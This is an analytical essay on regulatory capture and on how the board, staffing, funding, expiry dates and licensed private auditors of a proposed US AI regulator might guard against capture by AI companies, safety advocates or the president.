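# Proposed safeguards against capture of an AI regulator

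## What regulatory capture is, and who might capture an AI regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions steadily shift away from the public interest and toward the interests of a particular group, usually the industry it regulates. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting, and it has since become a common objection to proposals for a government AI regulator. Some objectors expect large AI companies to capture the regulator, while others expect AI safety advocates to do so, meaning the researchers and campaigners who want governments to guard against severe harm from advanced AI. Some people would protect the regulator through rules on its board, staff, funding and lifespan. Others would have government license private regulators and auditors, or would require companies to disclose what they do, without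 creating a licensing body.

### Stigler's theory and Dal Bó's review

The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can coerce, which no company can, and an industry may want to use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (butter producers wished to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Stigler argued that industries usually prefer barriers against competitors to cash, because cash would attract new firms that would take a share of it. US oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in direct payments would have pleased the industry just as well. Stigler also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed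 US airlines, had not let a single new trunk line start since its creation in 1938.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. His theory also extended beyond business. He wrote of an industry "or other group of like-minded people" using the state for its purposes, which could include groups that promote a cause and sell nothing.

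Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the work that followed. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* reports that he defines capture as a process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. Much of the theory he covers describes a legislature that oversees an agency, which in turn regulates a firm. The agency knows things about the firm that the legislature does not, so the firm has reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet. Dal Bó also covers methods of influence that range from lobbying with information to the prospect of a job and outright pressure.

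### Corruption, lobbying and persuasion

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume of case studies, complain that people often use "capture" to mean corruption, influence or regulatory failure of any kind. Unlike bribery, which is illegal and involves a purchase, capture can happen entirely within the law. In the volume's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter think explicit purchases are rare in the United States and unspoken bargains more typical, whether through campaign contributions or the revolving door (the movement of staff between a regulator and the organisations it oversees or hears from).

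Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy, and capture is one possible result. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count industry influence as capture only when it produces policy against the public interest. They add that regulators need some of the information companies give them, particularly in AI.

It is harder to tell whether a regulator has been captured when industry has merely persuaded it, since companies sometimes have the better argument. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose chapter Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that in a complex field an agency pursuing the public interest may still look friendly to industry because it has to get specialised information from business, and that this can be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. James Kwak, who wrote another of the chapters, describes a more worrying case he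 calls "cultural capture", in which officials come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe they are serving the public. Kwak told ProMarket, an economics publication, that this is more an outcome than a strategy. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public and companies deliberately set out to bring it about. Their definition excludes officials who changed course on good evidence, but it may also exclude those who absorbed a slanted view over years of friendly meetings, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

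### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that argument or evidence could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the special interest;
- action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

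Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough to prove capture, since almost any rule benefits someone, and neither is showing a motive. Carpenter and Moss accept that this demanding standard will miss some real cases, but they think it is far more common to see capture where there is none. They regard the Civil Aeronautics Board as probably the closest to a proven American case, but think even it falls short on the third point.

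A hypothetical AI rule shows how hard the standard is to meet. Suppose a regulator requires a $20 million outside safety test before the release of any powerful new model. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for the test, but a start-up with $15 million in the bank cannot. The large companies argued for the rule, and the test does catch some dangerous models. These facts alone don't show whether anyone has captured the regulator.

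An accuser must first say what the public interest requires, for instance that the harm prevented should exceed the cost of testing plus the cost of lost competition. That standard is usable, but the harm prevented depends on the probability of accidents that have never happened, and reasonable people's estimates of it will differ by orders of magnitude. The accuser must then show that the rule shifted away from the public interest. If no cheaper test finds the same dangers, the regulator wrote the rule a neutral body would have written, and the start-up's exit is an unfortunate side effect. If a $10 million test would work as well, the extra $10 million begins to look like evidence of a shift. Finally, the accuser must show that the large companies pressed for the more expensive test in order to burden their rivals, and that the officials moved because of it. Speeches in favour of the test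 do not show this, because a company that sincerely feared accidents would have made the same speeches. Early drafts, meeting records and internal emails might, but outsiders seldom get them.

Real rules are mixed in this way. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, gives two examples. Large firms bear the costs of US drug approval far more easily than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but also drove many small ones out. Historians have also overturned at least one textbook accusation of capture, that existing broadcasters quietly influenced the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast spectrum. Moss and Carpenter report that a study in the volume found essentially no evidence for this and found that every major interest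 group, including listeners, had backed the decision.

Proof of capture would not settle what to do with the rule. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs, C the value that capture destroys, and η the minimum net benefit that makes a rule worth having. Moss and Carpenter call capture strong if B − K − C is below η, and weak if it is not. Suppose the invented test applies to ten models a year and prevents $400 million of expected harm. The adequate $10 million version would cost $100 million in all. The more expensive version wastes another $100 million, and lost competition costs $50 million, so C is $150 million. If η is zero, capture is weak, because the rule still leaves the public $150 million better off. The sensible response is to keep the test but make it cheaper. Abolishing it would make sense only if C exceeded $300 million. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite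 rare.

### The fear of capture by AI companies

There are three reasons to expect industry to capture an AI regulator. The first is expertise, because companies know how their models work and what went wrong in training, while officials depend largely on what the companies choose to tell them. The second is money. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. The third is Stigler's worry that incumbents will use regulation to keep out new entrants. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that technology-specific laws entrench incumbents, because a few well-organised companies gain from a badly designed restriction while the losses are spread thinly over everyone else.

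Companies may also want weak rules. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get a regulation softened or left unenforced, and they think most of the recent alarm about capture concerns it. The distinction matters when designing safeguards, because a safeguard against needless licensing rules does little to make a regulator enforce the rules it has.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts to ask which of these they expected. The experts came from government, research and civil society, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They mainly feared three outcomes: no regulation at all, weak regulation, and regulation that favours some public goals at the expense of others. Companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three interviews, and one expert dismissed the idea of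 regulatory barriers to entry in an industry where a single training run costs billions. The table lists the channels of influence that the experts most often called important and three that they seldom raised.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials toward some problems and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Direct contact, from private meetings to salon dinners | 13 |
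| Academic capture | Funding and computing power that shape what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Deference to technical prestige or to famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over journalists and coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stalling the work of standards bodies | 1 |
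| Information overload | Flooding officials with comments | 1 |

The experts gave these opinions in early 2024, before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Most did not think that companies had captured US policy by then. They also named 14 goals that AI regulation ought to serve, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. With so little agreement on the public interest, anyone alleging capture would struggle to meet even the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

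In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted methods of corporate influence into 27 patterns and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The team found 249 instances of the patterns. The most common types were efforts to shape public argument and what they call "elusion of law", such as ignoring or misreading privacy and copyright rules. The most common argument, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

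A count like this covers only what reporters wrote about, so it misses private meetings that nobody leaks. The choice of articles also matters, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The coding took judgment as well. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their differences, they had picked identical patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. Most importantly, the study counts tactics, and a tactic such as ignoring copyright law may not influence any regulator. The study is decent evidence that industry uses these tactics, but Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not address whether the tactics affected regulatory outcomes.

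### The fear of capture by safety advocates

The other fear usually draws on a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle named "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass bans that bootleggers profited from. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this theory to AI. It describes many safety advocates as undoubtedly sincere and says it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators, but it worries about their effect on officials who start out knowing little about the technology. In its account, advocates meet with these officials repeatedly, establish which problems matter, and marginalize other perspectives. The agenda shifts toward controls, which large companies then shape so that the costs fall on smaller rivals.

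In this version the companies still profit, so it is a theory of industry capture with advocates as unwitting helpers. In a stronger version, the advocates are the captors. Carpenter and Moss allow for this, noting that certain activists may value safety or the environment more than the public does. Stigler's own theory is little help here. According to ProMarket, Peltzman concedes that it has no role for groups like Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, which plainly influence environmental rules. For AI, the claim would be that a regulator under advocates' influence weighs remote catastrophes more heavily than citizens would and gives up benefits that citizens want. That depends on whether citizens disagree with the advocates, which is an empirical question. The R Street Institute itself cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits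 as high. It thinks advocates are stoking these fears, but a regulator could equally cite the poll as a mandate.

Both fears came up in a dispute in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei fits both halves of Yandle's theory, since he heads a company that the law would cover and defends the law on safety grounds. The suspicion is therefore understandable, but the charge is a prediction and not yet proven, because the plan is only a proposal and no regulator has shifted in anyone's favor.

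Those who doubt the second fear reply that advocates have far fewer lobbyists than the companies and cannot match the jobs that companies can offer. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected industry to seek out whoever wrote the first AI rules, and another saw few credible AI policy leaders who had no industry ties and would not look for an industry job after government. This reply seems right about money but weaker on everything else. Agenda-setting, the channel experts named most often, requires access and a persuasive account of the problem, and advocates can have both. Wei and colleagues also heard that some government posts depend on outside funding, which companies can supply, but a foundation with a cause could supply it too.

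### Why a seat for public-interest groups cuts both ways

One long-standing remedy for industry capture is to bring in a third party. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed this idea in *Tripartism* and in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. When a regulator has some discretion and deals with the same companies repeatedly, the two sides learn to cooperate, but the same conditions encourage capture. The usual cures, such as rotating staff or limiting discretion, also damage cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the relationship and give public-interest groups real power within it. A company that wants a corrupt bargain then has to win over the group as well as the agency, and the group can expose a deal or act on it. Ayres and Braithwaite also concluded that some forms of capture are desirable.

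The protection depends on the third party wanting what the public wants. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's work, argues that they do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, so their plan is unlikely to serve the general welfare. This objection is especially strong for AI. A safety organisation with a seat and a veto would make it harder for a company to get lax enforcement, but it is also what people who fear capture by advocates have in mind. Giving the seat to a civil-rights group or an association of small developers would change the bias without removing it. Given the 14 goals that Wei and colleagues' experts named, whoever fills the seat also partly decides which version of the public interest the regulator hears.

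As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal agency dedicated to regulating AI. Bills including the FRONTIER Act are under way, as is a voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies.

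## Shielding the regulator through its board, staffing, funding and expiry date

One argument for creating an AI regulator despite the risk of capture is that the US government already intervenes without one. In June 2026 export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it, according to a Bloomberg report republished in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the moves excessive. Decisions like these follow no published standard and leave little record, so a favoured company or a persuasive adviser could sway them without outsiders knowing. If a regulator had written rules, critics could check its decisions against them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues that the realistic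 alternative to a regulator is more of this improvised intervention, and that careful design is the best answer to the fear of capture.

### The board

Most American proposals from 2026 copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In April, Thomas proposed an SRO for AI. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) called for an industry-funded body with a board of independent directors and industry representatives.

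Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, followed in July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Companies would at first voluntarily submit their models to the proposed body up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass its tests to deploy a model in the United States. Hassabis wants a majority of the board to be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC. Even David Sacks, who later called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", preferred this idea to direct government regulation.

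No such regulator exists yet. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create one, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort stalled. Daws (2026) wrote in October in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, might still permit industry leaders to set one up.

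Thomas's design is the most detailed. Most governors would be independent, with no material business tie to the regulated industry. The member companies would jointly elect the industry governors, because giving each company its own seat would make it easier for one firm to push rules that burden its rivals. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervising agency would decide which companies count as frontier developers, since incumbents could otherwise define the category to suit themselves.

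FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas recommends a similar margin of two or three seats. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns of "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest pull a board away from public priorities. A little drift would overturn a margin this thin, because each governor who changes sides shifts it by two votes.

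| Independent governors siding with industry | Board of 12 independent, 10 industry | Board of 13 independent, 10 industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12–10 | 13–10 |
| One | 11–11 | 12–11 |
| Two | 10–12 | 11–12 |

If a new rule needs a majority, a tie blocks it, so on the smaller board industry needs to win over one independent governor to stop a rule and two to pass one. Adding a thirteenth seat, held by an independent, removes the tie, but winning over two independents would still give industry control. For the independents to keep control after losing four of their number to industry, they would need to start with a margin of nine seats, which would leave little room for the industry knowledge that an SRO is supposed to supply. This assumes that the industry governors vote together. Thomas expects rivals to want each other scrutinised, because a rule burdens some developers more than others.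 That seems right for rules that hit one company hardest, but less so for matters such as low fines, where their interests coincide.

The definition of independence doesn't exclude advocates, since someone who works for a campaign group has no business tie to an AI developer. Thomas's approval rule would do more to keep them out. On a 12–10 board, a candidate for an independent seat would need votes from six of the ten industry governors and seven of the twelve sitting independent governors. A known ally of the companies would probably be rejected by the independent governors, and a campaigner for halting AI development would be rejected by the industry governors. Successful candidates are likely to be moderates whom both groups can tolerate.

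The drawback is that five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate for an independent seat, because each candidate needs six industry votes. The industry bloc could also gain control of the board by rejecting every replacement when independent governors' terms end. Two vacancies would turn the independents' 12–10 majority into a 10–10 tie, and a third would give industry the majority. Thomas would have a majority-independent committee pick the candidates and let the supervising agency veto them, but neither power fills an empty seat. Keeping governors in office until their successors are approved would prevent these vacancies.

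The first independent governors would have no predecessors to approve them. Thomas proposes that the statute either name them or create a selection committee with members from industry, the supervising agency, civil society and politics. The choice matters a great deal because these governors would vote on their own successors.

Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, but its record gives some reason to doubt that a public majority is enough to prevent capture. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a former FINRA enforcement chief considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year. SLCG advises securities litigation firms,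 so it isn't a neutral judge, and lenient enforcement doesn't prove capture. If the critics are right, though, FINRA has undergone corrosive capture despite its public majority.

A board could also exclude industry. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points to the international accounting standards board, which began in 1973 as a club run by the profession. A 2001 reform made it independent of the industry that funded it. Members had to leave their firms and work for the board full-time, and a separate foundation paid them. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. This model gives the veto to public officials instead of industry, so protection against advocates would depend on how those officials used it.

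Rules about board seats also leave the regulator's purpose undecided. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem, since the special regulator it proposes would deal only with severe security and safety risks. Many safety advocates have the same priorities as Google, so a narrow remit could suit both groups suspected of capture, at the expense of people worried about privacy or jobs. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public-interest groups and protect funding for work on privacy and other rights.

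### Control by the president

Until 2026, Congress could give a regulator some independence by allowing the president to dismiss its leaders only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had this protection, and its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms. President Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, and she sued (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove officials in this way. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

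The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) explains that the exception is based on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. A new AI agency would have no such tradition.

The president is therefore a third danger, besides industry and advocates. A president who can dismiss the regulator at will could use it to reward a friendly company or punish a critical one, or could let whichever side the president listens to control it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the current administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. Presidential control isn't always capture, since an elected president may be doing what voters asked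 for, but it lets anyone who wins over the White House influence the agency without having to persuade it directly.

Thomas would respond by relying on the SRO's private nonprofit board for independence, because the president could not dismiss its members. The supervising agency would be under political control wherever in government it was placed, so Thomas would choose it for its expertise and build it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models.

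This protection is only partial. The Constitution limits giving public power to private bodies, so the agency would have to approve every SRO rule, and some courts have indicated that it must also be able to edit the rules. In Thomas's design, the agency would approve the budget too. A president could therefore stop the board from acting far more easily than compel it to act, which helps whoever wants weak rules. If the board is idle, Thomas would let the agency demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response is inadequate, but an administration that dislikes regulation would seldom use that power.

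The board's private status might not survive a court challenge either. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nominally private body that Google cites as a model, as part of the government and struck down its members' job protections. That case differs in that the SEC appoints the accounting board's members, whereas Thomas's governors would largely choose their own successors. Self-selection would also leave voters with little means of correcting a board that one side had captured. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but opposes using them to replace public oversight.

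### The revolving door

Staffing rules are meant to stop officials from favouring past or future employers. A cooling-off period bars a former official from working for a given organisation, or a new official from ruling on it, for a set time. Recusal means standing aside from a particular decision. Higher pay for officials makes a later job in industry less attractive. US ethics rules already bar former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, and generally keep new officials out of specific matters that involve an employer from the past year.

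Studies disagree about whether officials go easy on future employers. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compared US patent examiners' decisions with their later careers. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that went on to hire them, and much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. The patents were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

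*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The results mostly fit the theory that lawyers who hope for a private job enforce the law more aggressively to show their skill, though there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

The two results may differ because the employers wanted different things. A law firm benefits from hiring a formidable litigator, while a company with a pending patent application benefits from a lenient examiner. An official who tests AI models looks more like the patent examiner, because the obvious future employers are the few companies whose models are under review. But those companies also need people who are good at finding faults, so a reputation for rigour would have some value.

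Strict limits would be expensive in a field with so few experts. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Suppose an engineer spends four years at the regulator and must then stay out of the industry for one. Even if the regulator matches industry pay, the year out could cost the engineer $1 million, or $250,000 for each year of service. A government agency would also pay much less than industry. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill from June (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would cap the pay of CAISI's technical experts at the vice president's salary, which is below $300,000.

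The private SRO could pay market rates, which is one of Thomas's main reasons for preferring it. Thomas would also have member companies lend staff to help draft the rules. This would keep the SRO's knowledge current, but the borrowed staff would help write rules for companies they expect to return to. A serious cooling-off rule would forbid such loans. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to make evaluation a career of its own, with conflict-of-interest rules that discourage people from using the job as a route to an AI company, and scholarships in return for public service. This approach would take years to produce experienced staff.

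CAISI has already lost a director to concern about such ties. Mitchell (2026) reported in April, in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall during onboarding. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of the Anthropic connection. Fall resigned after about three months. Given Amodei's campaign for safety legislation, a link to Anthropic could trouble both people who fear company influence and people who fear safety advocates.

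Most staffing rules do little to prevent capture by advocacy groups. The federal recusal rule covers any recent employer, including a nonprofit, but only in matters with specific parties, such as a dispute over one company's model. Advocacy groups usually want general rules, which their former employees may normally work on. A ban on later industry jobs doesn't affect someone who plans to return to a think tank, and neither rule covers a foundation that pays for an official's fellowship. To treat industry and advocacy groups alike, the rules would have to cover every organisation that lobbies the regulator, and its major funders. Applied strictly, that would exclude many of the academics who understand the technology.

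Wei and colleagues recommend remedies for industry influence, including more technical expertise in government and civil society, funding that does not depend on companies, and stronger transparency and ethics requirements. They also want civil society to have better access to policymakers, though that would worry anyone who fears capture by advocates.

### Funding

Hassabis expects most of the standards body's money to come from industry. Thomas would collect it through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate. If customers spent $400 billion a year on computing for AI, limits of 0.1% and 0.2% would give the regulator between $400 million and $800 million. This arrangement would prevent an angry developer from cutting off the money, while limiting how far the regulator could expand. The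 levy would spread the burden widely but imperfectly, since Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

Nguyen and colleagues would set different funding rules for different kinds of work. For the standards that define a safe or properly tested model, they would accept "no dollar generated by an AI company", partly because credit-rating agencies lost public trust after taking fees from the issuers they rated. Companies could pay for shared testing tools. Organisations with a public-interest record would carry out the evaluations. Companies would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

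Thomas's levy would fail this test for standards, because much of the money would come from AI companies' own spending. A compulsory levy would protect the regulator from companies threatening to stop paying almost as well as a tax would. But a regulator whose income rises with spending on computing has a reason not to slow that spending, even if no company threatens it.

Refusing industry money creates other risks. Annual funding from Congress lets lobbyists and the White House regularly try to restrict the budget. Relying on philanthropy may give advocates an advantage, since the foundations most willing to pay for AI safety standards are probably those that already consider AI dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues ask for "neutral" money, so their rule needs a test for donors as well as companies.

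Obernolte and Trahan's draft would authorise $100 million a year in public money for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI charge fees to large developers and the private auditors it licenses. The fees could not exceed CAISI's costs, and CAISI could spend them without further approval from Congress. At Thomas's benchmark salary, $100 million would pay for 100 engineers and leave nothing for computing.

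### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, CAISI's legal foundation, the duty to publish safety plans and the government's power to write rules about those plans would end three years after enactment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the auditing system and the limits on state AI laws would expire then too.

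Supporters of sunset clauses can argue that capture often builds up slowly and that AI changes too fast for permanent rules. An expiry date means that a captured regulator's defenders must assemble a majority to keep it, where otherwise its opponents would need one to change it. In principle, this works equally well whether companies or advocates have captured the regulator.

But three years may be too short to learn much. Large developers would have a year to publish their plans and hire an auditor, with further audits every six months. If the audits began at month 12, Congress would have results from about four rounds by month 30, with only six months left to pass a renewal. The Cato Institute's main concern is that volatile politics could then end a system that had only just begun to work.

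Each renewal also gives lobbyists another opportunity, and opponents of the rules have the easier task. They need to block renewal only once, while supporters must win over both houses of Congress and usually the president. The draft partly offsets this by letting the limits on state laws expire at the same time, so companies that let the federal rules lapse could face a variety of state rules instead. Those companies would benefit most if Congress renewed only the limits on state laws, which would be harder if it had to hold a single vote on the whole package.

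American states have experimented with sunset laws since Colorado passed the first general one in 1976. About 35 others followed within a few years, and roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs. Texas kept its system and has used it to abolish dozens of agencies. In 2017, however, its legislature ended the regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had held up the renewal to force a special session on other matters, including a bill on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The legislature renewed the board in the special session and did not pass the bathroom bill. Politicians could hold up the renewal of an AI regulator with a fixed expiry date in the same way, for reasons unrelated to AI.

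Expiry dates can also limit individual decisions. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and could be renewed only on a new finding. Keeping a model off the market for a year would take both orders and three renewals. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and could then go to court.

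These limits mainly protect companies against an overcautious regulator or a vindictive president. They do nothing about a captured official who never issues an order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still act on other grounds, however, and in June the administration used an export control against Anthropic.

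## Licensing private regulators and auditors

Rules about boards, budgets and expiry dates protect a single regulator, so anyone who evades them gains influence over how every company is overseen. Another approach splits the work among private organisations that compete for business. Government decides what they must achieve and which may operate.

### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments make AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would probably cover. Their proposal addresses two problems, the first of which is a "technical deficit": legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad aims into workable technical requirements as fast as AI changes. Governments have responded by leaving the detail to industry standards bodies.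 This creates a "democratic deficit", because engineers who mostly work for the companies concerned end up making political choices. Leaving the detail to a private institute did little harm in 1836, when one wrote safety standards for steamboat boilers, because everyone agreed on the aim of preventing explosions, whereas people disagree about what counts as bias in a hiring system.

A regulatory market would work as follows:

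1. Government sets the required outcome, either as a number (a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one and may switch.
4. The regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the company and, where government has authorised it, imposes fines.
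5. Government audits the results, and can suspend a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, not leniency, because all of them must achieve the same outcome. This is plausible when government can count the outcome, as it can with car accidents. It is less plausible in their example for frontier AI, the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. In that example, an expert group would license companies that attack models to find weaknesses, and would judge whether the companies' tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. Nobody can count the attacks that a good test prevented, so a lax regulator could look much like a competent one for years.

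### Whether many regulators are harder to capture than one

Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators, which need to sell their services to AI companies, might help those companies cheat. They rely on government to check results and credibly threaten to revoke licences. They argue that a market could make this oversight easier, because officials could get information from several regulators, each with a reason to expose rivals that win clients by cheating. Officials might also have only five or ten regulators to watch instead of 1,000 companies.

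That last advantage disappears for frontier AI, which only a few companies develop. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. They also cite two cases in which governments relied on others for checks and neglected to supervise them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were protected from liability for mistaken ratings and had no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the checks it had delegated.

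In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that many groups besides AI companies have reason to capture a central regulator. Advanced AI threatens the income of universities, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, which include some of the most powerful lobbies in the United States. A central regulator would give them one place to press for rules that slow AI down or make it less useful. For instance, a profession could ask that a licensed member review any AI output that competes with its work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle these conflicts openly.

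Under Ball's alternative, developers could choose to seek certification from a private body, and those that earned it would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misuse their models. A government commission would license the certifiers, and if it revoked a licence, all of that certifier's clients would lose their protection. Developers would therefore have reason to avoid a lax certifier, because its failure with one client could expose all the others to lawsuits. The penalty may be too severe to use, though, because a commission might hesitate to strip several leading developers of protection at once. The commission would also still be a single body that companies could target with lobbying. To limit what such lobbying could achieve, Ball would deny the commission broad power to make rules and confine its reviews to applicants' technical competence.

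Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, argue that having many private regulators with overlapping duties would protect against capture, because even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them. Their mathematical model does not include capture, so it does not test this argument. The protection also depends on the overlap, since a company that chooses its own regulator needs to find only one that is willing to go easy on it.

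Bova and colleagues modelled how government should pay private regulators. In their model, a regulator either invests in good detection or skimps, and some companies behave safely only when they see that their regulator has invested. If government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught, good regulators deter misconduct, so they catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing, and the companies behave unsafely again. In the model, it works better to pay regulators routinely and withhold the money when they miss something they should have caught. If a regulator that skimps catches nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good detection. But government can withhold the payment only if it finds out for itself what the regulators missed, so it still needs its own experts.

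### The FRONTIER Act and the state bills

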